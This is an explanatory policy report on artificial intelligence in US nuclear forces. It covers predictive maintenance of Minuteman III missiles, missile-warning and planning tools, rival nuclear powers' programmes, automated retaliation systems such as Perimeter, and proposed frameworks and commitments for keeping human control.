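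| Method | Failures prevented | Failures missed | Sound parts replaced | Parts used | Missile-days off alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for failure | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Flag only strong signs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Flag weak signs too | 7 | 1 | 20 | 28 | 37 |

Flagging weak signs keeps the most missiles on alert, but it uses more than twice as many parts. If the depot has only 20 and nobody still makes the part, the stock would run out within the six months. The stricter setting would then be better, unless the depot could test the sound parts and return them to service. Crews would also notice that 20 of the 27 parts they had replaced on the program's advice were sound, and might start to ignore its advice.

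These errors are much easier to study than mistakes in missile warning. In the example, one part in 50 fails, whereas real attacks are far rarer. Engineers can also compare the predictions with what happens over the next few months. But a part that a crew has replaced early can no longer fail in service, so engineers have to test the removed parts to find out whether the warnings were right.

### Results in military fleets

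The armed services gave GAO some impressive figures for predictive maintenance:

| Fleet | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided over six years |
| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime and 6% greater availability after 18 months |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
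| Navy F/A-18 and related jets | About 80% fewer episodes in which pilots suffered from problems such as lack of oxygen |
| Air Force B-1 bombers | An estimated $5 million saved on ten aircraft in two years |

In one case, sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a gearbox fault that might have caused a failure within a few hours. An Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives.

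The services reported these figures themselves, and GAO found that the services generally had no measures that could show whether predictive maintenance had caused the improvements. Avoided landings are also hard to count. The Navy's result may partly reflect other changes, since episodes had risen from 13 in 2010 to 165 in 2017, which gave the Navy strong reasons to try several remedies. None of the services regularly replaced parts based on forecasts in 2022, so the results came from limited trials.

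Crews' failure to act on advice and shortages of spare parts also limited the benefit of predictive maintenance. During the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the program's advice, partly because some of its algorithms were wrong. The crew acted on more of the advice in a second trial, after engineers had corrected the algorithms and the Navy had coached the sailors. At the time of GAO's visit, the Air Force had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on its KC-135 refuelling aircraft. A 2023 Pentagon audit found that parts shortages had reduced the availability of B-52 bombers and led crews to take more parts from other aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *The U.S. Air Force Failed To Manage B-52 Parts* (2023).

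Seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open in January 2026. In two of these, GAO recommended that the Air Force, which operates the ICBMs and nuclear bombers, set measurable goals for predictive maintenance and monitor its results. The case for predictive maintenance in nuclear forces therefore rests mainly on experience with other equipment. That experience is encouraging, but availability may improve less for ICBMs, because STRATCOM officials told GAO that the Air Force already meets its daily requirements. The main benefit might be savings in labour and parts.

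### Minuteman III and its 60 data systems

The Air Force first deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and expected it to serve for ten years. Because its replacement, Sentinel, is late, Minuteman III may have to remain in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). Officials say the missile is performing well, but they are less sure how long the ground electronics will last. Fully training a missile maintainer takes about six years, so the Air Force cannot fix a maintenance problem quickly by hiring more people.

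On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked companies about an AI agent that could collect the Minuteman III missile's design drawings, maintenance records and other data in a single interface, almost in real time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that the data are spread over about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives and shared networks. Staff spend many hours assembling them to answer questions such as when a part may need replacing. The Air Force did not propose any role for the agent in launching missiles.

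The project is at an early stage. GovDash's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)*, a summary of the official notice, gives 8 October 2026 as the deadline for responses and describes the request as market research with no promise of a contract. The Air Force acknowledged that earlier attempts to build a central system had failed, and it must be able to find its own records before it can predict many equipment failures. OrangeSlices AI's *US Air Force RFI* reports that the Air Force had also asked companies in 2025 about a classified system to manage maintenance of NC3 equipment.

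Those records may also be wrong. The Air Force tracks motors from dismantled ICBMs in two inventory systems, but an audit found that staff did not reconcile the two each month (Air & Space Forces Magazine describes part of the system as manual). An AI interface that drew on both could give a clear answer based on the inaccurate inventory. A useful interface would show where the two disagree and the date of each record, so that someone could count the motors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon fund data and evaluation support teams at its commands, and these teams could do some of this checking.

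Combining the records also creates a security risk. An intruder in one of 60 separate systems might learn little, but one who got into a central interface could see which missiles were unreliable and which parts were running out. An intruder who could change the data might hide a fault or make crews waste scarce parts. The first phase would cover sensitive but unclassified data. The Air Force might add secret data later, and it would be safer to decide first who can search across all the records.

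A readiness figure can also overstate how reliable the missiles are. Flight tests are one of the best checks on reliability, but since 2020 the Air Force has been allowed to conduct fewer of them each year to save parts. By the rule of three, even 20 successful flights in a row would show only that the failure rate was probably below 15 percent. A model that put it at 2 percent would rely mostly on tests of individual parts and on assumptions about how they age. If every silo contained the same kind of ageing capacitor, many could fail at about the same time, and a model that treated the failures as independent would understate that risk.

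### What the nuclear laboratories' supercomputers model

Mineiro supported her third premise at the CSIS debate by saying that most investment in supercomputers came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American warheads. She said NNSA used the computers to model the effects of nuclear weapons. She probably exaggerated its share of investment, given how much technology companies were already spending on data centres, but NNSA does depend heavily on simulation.

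After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories needed other ways to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They use simulations to calculate how materials change over time and how those changes would affect a warhead's performance. Engineers may also build a digital twin, a computer model of a particular object that they update with measurements from that object. They could use a missile's twin, for example, to estimate how a worn part would affect the parts around it.

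Most of the work in simulating warheads is solving equations from physics. Machine learning can speed this up by approximating the slowest calculations, and engineers can check the approximations against the full calculations. They can also check the simulations against laboratory experiments, records of past explosive tests and disassembled warheads. These checks make simulation well suited to assessing warheads.

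Modelling the effects of nuclear weapons is less relevant to a crisis. Simulations of blast and fallout can provide the casualty estimates an adviser would give a president, although those estimates also depend on the weather and where people are sheltering. The simulations don't predict whether an enemy would retaliate or stop fighting. Mineiro went from modelling the effects of weapons to thinking about how the United States would use them, but NNSA's success with modelling is little evidence that AI can do that thinking.

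### Six missiles on the wrong aircraft

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded a B-52 bomber with six cruise missiles carrying nuclear warheads instead of dummies. The bomber stood at Minot overnight and then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where a ground crew noticed the mistake. For about 36 hours, nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. Several people had failed to make checks that would have revealed the error.

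Scharre told the story to show that the American nuclear enterprise makes serious mistakes and that expecting it to add an unreliable technology successfully was a fantasy. Andrews saw the history of such accidents as a reason to give people better tools. Both arguments have some force. An organisation that skips checks may also neglect its software, but a system that blocks a missile's release until someone has completed a check guards against staff skipping it because they are tired or assume a colleague has already done it.

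For this failure, Andrews's argument supports automation more than machine learning. A tag reader could scan each missile and use a simple rule to check it against the order. But if the record wrongly listed a live warhead as a dummy, the scan would confirm the mistake. A radiation detector would provide a separate check because it measures the warhead itself. The unreconciled motor inventories suggest that the Air Force could still gain a good deal from software that only compares two lists.

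### Why critics accept many of these uses

Lin, like Scharre, is open to using AI in routine peacetime work. Among the possibly helpful uses, he lists predictive maintenance and planning before a conflict, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile.

Lin considers a use of AI less risky when little is at stake, companies are already developing it commercially, people have time to review the output, success is clearly defined, and operators can contain a failure. Predictive maintenance does well on these criteria. Airlines already use it, a mechanic can inspect the part, and a bad prediction usually affects one missile or aircraft at a time. The risk rises if one program sets the maintenance schedule for every ICBM, because a single error could affect the whole force.

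Flight-path planning also has fairly clear criteria, such as fuel, terrain and known air defences. A draft of a complete war plan is harder to judge. Reviewers can check whether its aircraft exist and can arrive on time, but not whether the enemy will behave as the draft assumes. Lin makes the general point that people can recognise a bad output only if they can test it against the truth. Planners can therefore rely on AI more for timetables than for strategy.

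### From peacetime planning to a crisis

A tool that meets Lin's standards in peacetime may fail them in a war, even with the same software, because planners may have less time to review its drafts. In three weeks they can question a draft's assumptions and check for outdated data, but in three minutes they can do little more than accept or reject it.

Conventional forces have already used planning tools in urgent operations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven system in the war with Iran. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technology experts working beside Transportation Command's operators prototyped dozens of apps during the same war. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target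 options ‘within seconds’*, describes another tool intended for rapid use. None of these cases involved nuclear weapons, but they make it plausible that officers in a nuclear crisis would use the tools they used every day.

Some developers present this movement as a benefit. *Media Monitor* describes a Scale AI publication on how AI agents can bring the rigour of deliberate planning to fast-moving situations. Software can do the same calculations in those situations, but much of the rigour comes from people having time to challenge the first draft. Rules for approving a tool could therefore specify a minimum review time as well as the tool's task. That minimum would be hard to meet in the half hour after a missile launch, especially if STRATCOM had to produce new options in the couple of minutes that Cotton had in mind.

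## Other nuclear powers and the limits agreed or proposed

A common argument for putting AI into nuclear command is that Russia and China are doing so and the United States must keep up. The strength of this argument depends on what those countries are building and whether an American program would be a useful response. Rivals also react to American systems, so a tool that makes the United States feel safer may make another nuclear power more likely to fire first.

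### The argument from keeping up

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, makes a cautious version of the argument in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*. He says the American armed forces adopt new technology too slowly far more often than too quickly, and that the Pentagon should speed up only the uses of AI that have proved effective, nuclear or otherwise. He also says the United States wants no AI in the deeper parts of nuclear command.

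The best public evidence on China comes from its military's procurement requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large share of them. The military wanted software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, to support targeting, and to detect American ships and submarines. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests do not show whether the military adopted any of the results.

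Public Chinese military contract requests do not appear to focus on automated nuclear launch. This is only mildly reassuring, because the military published them to attract companies from outside the usual defence industry and would almost certainly keep a nuclear command project secret.

Even less is known about Russia, which Horowitz calls the "wild card". The little evidence available suggests that Russian officials are also sceptical about letting machines decide on a launch. But Russia inherited a partly automated retaliation system from the Soviet Union, and it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon and could wait off an enemy's coast. Horowitz says he has no idea what North Korea's government thinks.

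A rival's use of AI is a reason for the United States to use it only if going without would put the country at a disadvantage. It plainly could in hunting submarines or coordinating drones, but it is hard to see how it would in missile warning. A Chinese program that detects launches faster doesn't make an American warning crew worse at its job, and a bad American program is no better because China has one too. Where Chinese AI does threaten American forces, Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception, resilience and ways to defeat China's sensors, none of which requires AI in nuclear command.

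The argument is stronger when it concerns speed. If AI lets an enemy destroy command posts within minutes, a slower defender might lose the ability to respond. Horowitz answers that a country with a secure second-strike capability, or forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, can respond however fast the attack comes. American submarines provide such forces, as long as an order can still reach them. A faster enemy is therefore a better reason to strengthen the thin line than to speed up the president's decision.

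### When one side's gain frightens the other

Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces rapidly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against the view that AI will weaken strategic stability, and concludes that there is too little evidence to decide between them.

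Early warning is the most promising use of AI for improving stability. A government that trusts its sensors has less reason to act on a doubtful signal, and better warning does not endanger other countries' missiles. If AI reduced false alarms in Washington and Moscow, both countries would be safer.

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on trucks that move around to avoid attack. Drones could track the trucks, and software could combine the drones' images with other intelligence almost instantly, which would make the missiles easier to destroy. Russia or China might then feel pressure to fire the missiles before losing them.

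Horowitz points out that a truck can move after it has been located and before a weapon arrives. As a rough example, if analysts need ten minutes to find a truck in satellite images, a missile takes another 25 minutes to arrive, and the truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,710 square kilometres. Software that halved the analysts' time would reduce the area only to about 1,260 square kilometres. If an armed drone were already nearby and the whole process took five minutes, the area would be about 35 square kilometres.

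Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, describes in ChinaTalk a conventional weapon that loiters in the region and strikes a mobile launcher as soon as the order comes. He sees a possible benefit for arms control, because the United States would no longer need to reserve a nuclear weapon for that target and might eventually need fewer of them. But a Chinese planner could see the same weapon as a way to disarm China without using nuclear weapons.

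An attacker would still need near-perfect results. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, about ten survive. At 99 percent, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is only 37 percent. (This assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which would not be true if one network failure hid them all.) Few leaders would attack at those odds. But the country that owns the launchers does not know how good the attacker's tracking is, so it has to plan for the possibility that almost none will survive.

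Submarines are harder to find. AI could help by sifting data from sensors in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But Horowitz doubts that uncrewed vehicles could follow submarines in real time, because the vehicles have little power and communicate poorly under water. The task would also require an enormous number of sensors.

This complicates the debate between Mineiro and Scharre. Scharre, the critic, thought it sensible to use computer vision to find mobile launchers, and by his standard it is, since analysts can check the results against other pictures. But it may be worse for stability than some of the uses he opposed. A launcher-finding program could frighten a rival because it works, whereas a false-track filter in an American warning centre frightens nobody abroad, even if it errs often.

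A rival is unlikely to object to software that corrects out-of-date flight routes, but it may object to software that speeds up strike planning. If STRATCOM could produce a new strike plan in minutes, a rival that moved its missiles during a crisis could no longer count on the Americans needing hours to adjust. The rival cannot tell whether the software is meant to give a president more choice or to prepare a surprise attack.

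Horowitz's main prediction is that states confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI, while those that lack it may hand decisions to machines or to junior commanders. He therefore worries much more about North Korea than about the United States. He also acknowledges that if American forces become good enough, even Russia and China may doubt that they could retaliate and adopt riskier arrangements in response.

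### China's move towards launch on warning

China is moving towards launch on warning, according to the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military. The posture resembles America's launch under attack. China has long relied instead on being able to absorb a first strike and retaliate later.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite an estimate that China's arsenal will also grow, from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. Horowitz thinks one motive is China's decades-old fear that the United States could destroy its leadership and weapons in a first strike.

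A Chinese leader who adopts this posture would, like the American president, have to decide within minutes whether to launch on the strength of a warning. China's crews would also have less experience running such a system. China would then also face the risks of a false alarm and of AI making one more convincing, and any missiles it launched by mistake would be aimed at the United States or its allies. Americans would therefore benefit if China's warning systems became more accurate, even though China is a rival.

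The argument for keeping up with rivals looks weak here. If both countries speed up their response because the other has done so, each has less time to find out that a warning is false. Lin's second principle is that AI in nuclear command can't be judged apart from the forces it serves, which implies that nuclear posture matters at least as much as the software. He notes that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would not need to launch them on warning, so a false warning would be less dangerous.

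### Perimeter and an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union deployed a partly automated system for retaliation during the Cold War. It is known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, and some form of it may still be in use. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
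3. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership.
4. If it could not, it assumed the leaders were dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Other accounts add that rockets would then fly over the country and broadcast the launch order. Specialists disagree about the details and about whether Perimeter was ever fully operational. As described, the system used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and a person still had to take the final step.

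The system was designed for defence, and it had one advantage for stability, which was that a leader who trusted it did not have to launch on a doubtful warning for fear of dying before giving the order. But it would have left the decision to an officer who was cut off from the government and knew little except that there had been an explosion. If a warhead had exploded by accident while communications were down, the explosion would have counted under the rules as an attack that had killed the leadership.

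Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in a War on the Rocks article in 2019 and have since renewed the call. They worry that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond, so an enemy might believe it could destroy American command before the president gave an order. They argue that an automated system would deter such an attack by making retaliation certain.

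Mineiro's case does not support this proposal, because she excluded automated authority to release nuclear weapons. The United States also has other ways to deal with the same danger. Submarines would survive an attack on Washington, the succession laws provide another person to give the order, and Winnefeld's delayed response would let a president arrange retaliation in advance while keeping the power to cancel it. A dead hand would add some certainty only if every surviving leader were out of contact, and it would create a new way to start a war by mistake.

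### An experiment on automated threats

Perimeter was meant to deter an attack, but a government could also use automation to make threats. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that the threat would be more believable if a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences. Strategists compare handing over control in this way to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

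Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Europe, including Britain, if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically when it detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

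| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | None (about 39% in both) |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
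| Effect on the perceived risk of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant effect |

In the 2023 study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Support for defying Putin was fairly high in both versions, at 42 to 47 percent. The 2024 study left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This made the two threats less distinct, which may explain why the effect on willingness to defy the threat was less clear.

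The politicians' results fit the theory poorly. They were more willing to back down from an automated threat, but did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, or may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The War on the Rocks summary calls automated threats "more credible" but does not mention that this held only for the public.

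In a real crisis, a government would also have to persuade its enemy that the system was switched on, whereas the scenario simply told participants that it was. The experiment measured only the target's reaction, but the leader making the threat would have to give up control of a nuclear war, which Horowitz thinks most leaders would hate to do. He adds that autocrats may be more tempted than elected leaders, because they distrust their subordinates and automation lets them rely on fewer people. The experiment is fair evidence that such a system might bring some advantage in a crisis, but much weaker evidence that anyone will build one.

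### What governments have promised

According to Horowitz, four of the nine nuclear-armed states have published commitments to human control: the United States, Britain, France and China. The wording of these commitments varies considerably. Russia has made no such pledge.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times | Any use of AI below the political level |
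| Joint paper by France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical, and what the human must be able to check |
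| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning, targeting and advice |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use | How AI may inform that decision |

Chris McGuire, then at the White House, recalls in ChinaTalk suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defence officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. The commitment got into the Nuclear Posture Review, he says, almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

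The posture review's promise is the broadest American one, because it covers "informing" a decision as well as executing it. Congress enacted Section 1638, so a new administration cannot simply replace it as it could a posture review. But the clause quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* covers only "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". An AI system could write the entire briefing a president relied on without breaching that clause, as long as people carried out the order.

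The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower still. Vaddi, who served in the administration that negotiated it, would not call it an agreement. After about two years of American effort, the two governments included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the statement deals with what most people think of first, whether leaders will let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. That is worth ruling out, but hardly anyone in either government was proposing it.

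Even the posture review may permit much more than it appears to. Lin imagines a command chain in which AI does everything from processing the satellite data to giving the national leader a confident recommendation, and the leader then decides. A human is in the loop but has only the information the machine supplied, and people tend to defer to machines. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which are also vague but at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to contribute.

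This gap has become more important as military use of AI has grown. In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). It is unclear from the remark which systems use them, so it neither proves Mineiro's claim about the whole of nuclear command nor shows a breach of the 2022 promise. Officials have not said whether interpreting those data counts as an action critical to informing the president.

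The commitments still lacked detail in late 2026. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in November, calls for international agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Sixty countries support a wider declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but Lin notes that it leaves each country to define words such as "responsible" and "appropriate".

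### Why nobody can inspect the promises

Lin's third principle is that nuclear powers are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to AI in this field, because none could check that the others were complying. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but not what a computer is doing. An inspector would have to read the code that was actually running, and a cheating government could disguise it. Horowitz also doubts that states would let foreigners examine the software in their nuclear systems.

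He is more hopeful about confidence-building measures, which reduce the danger of misunderstanding without requiring proof. These measures could include talks about human involvement in early warning, or an agreement on accidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War arrangement for incidents at sea. If an uncrewed vessel malfunctioned near a rival's submarine base, for example, its owner would have an established way to explain what happened.

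Such talks could also cover how each side interprets the other. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders come to rely on AI to interpret world events, American signals in a crisis may not have the effect diplomats expect. A public statement meant to calm Chinese officials would first pass through software that might classify it as a threat. The two governments could discuss this problem without opening their nuclear systems to each other.

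### Three ways to approve a use

As long as international limits remain vague, most practical restraint has to come from each country's own rules. Three American proposals offer ways to decide which uses of AI to allow.

Lin's five principles are the broadest. Three are described above. He also argues that countries can reduce the risks of their own AI by preferring uses that meet conditions such as low stakes and time for review, as predictive maintenance does. His fifth principle is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. It might flag worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons for an officer to review, or help confirm a person's identity from the way they walk. Lin treats his conditions as a checklist rather than a score because they have no common unit for weighing, say, more time against higher stakes.

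The Federation of American Scientists' framework focuses on testing. Several defence and nuclear agencies would write it together, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. They would measure how often a system invents information, test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on it. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the modernisation of the arsenal. The proposal gives more detail than Lin does about who should do the work, but it sets no pass mark, so officials could run the same tests and disagree in good faith about whether a system passed.

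Speakers at a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 were more concerned about AI outputs that had to support a rapid decision and that nobody could check than about outputs that people could check without time pressure. The workshop report recommends asking whether a change in doctrine or simpler equipment could achieve the same benefit as AI with less risk.

The false-track program for missile warning and a program that predicts failures of Minuteman III parts show how the proposals work in practice.

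| Test | False-track program | Part-failure program |
|---|---|---|
| Human control (Lin) | Good if it labels doubtful tracks, poor if it hides them | Good, since a mechanic can inspect the part |
| Link with nuclear posture (Lin) | Strong while a prompt launch is possible | Weak |
| Stakes and containment (Lin) | High stakes, partly contained by radar | Low stakes, if one error cannot affect every missile |
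| Clear measure of success (Lin) | Yes for familiar missiles, doubtful for new ones | Yes, though early replacement hides some results |
| Most useful trial (framework) | Tired crews, altered sensor data | Theft or alteration of maintenance records |
| Time to check (workshop) | Under two minutes for the first report | Days or weeks |

The maintenance program does well on every test, and officials could approve it subject to ordinary security rules. The warning program is not ruled out, but Lin's conditions favour a version that shows operators every track and labels the doubtful ones, so the warning centre can keep working if the software fails. The framework would also require trials with real crews before anyone relied on the labels. A version that hid tracks would need much stronger evidence.

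The workshop discussion shows how much judgment the tests leave to officials. Participants classed early warning with rule-based AI as a lower-stakes use, although its results have to support a very fast decision. Their reason may have been that the software has a long record or that people can inspect its rules. Either reason would be sensible, but neither applies to a machine-learning program that does the same job.

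All three proposals are better at finding dangers to the country that uses the software than dangers to its rivals. A program that locates Chinese mobile launchers could pass most of the tests, because analysts would have time in peacetime to check its answers, success would be easy to measure, and a mistake would do little harm. Lin warns that tracking an enemy's forces can encourage a first strike, but he doubts that countries will agree to limit such tools. His conditions for lower-risk uses address a different danger, the harm a country may do by misusing AI in its own nuclear systems. The program might also belong to a conventional intelligence unit that no nuclear review would cover. An approval process would therefore also need to ask, for intelligence and conventional programs as well as nuclear ones, what the other side will fear if the software works exactly as intended, and how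 it will respond.
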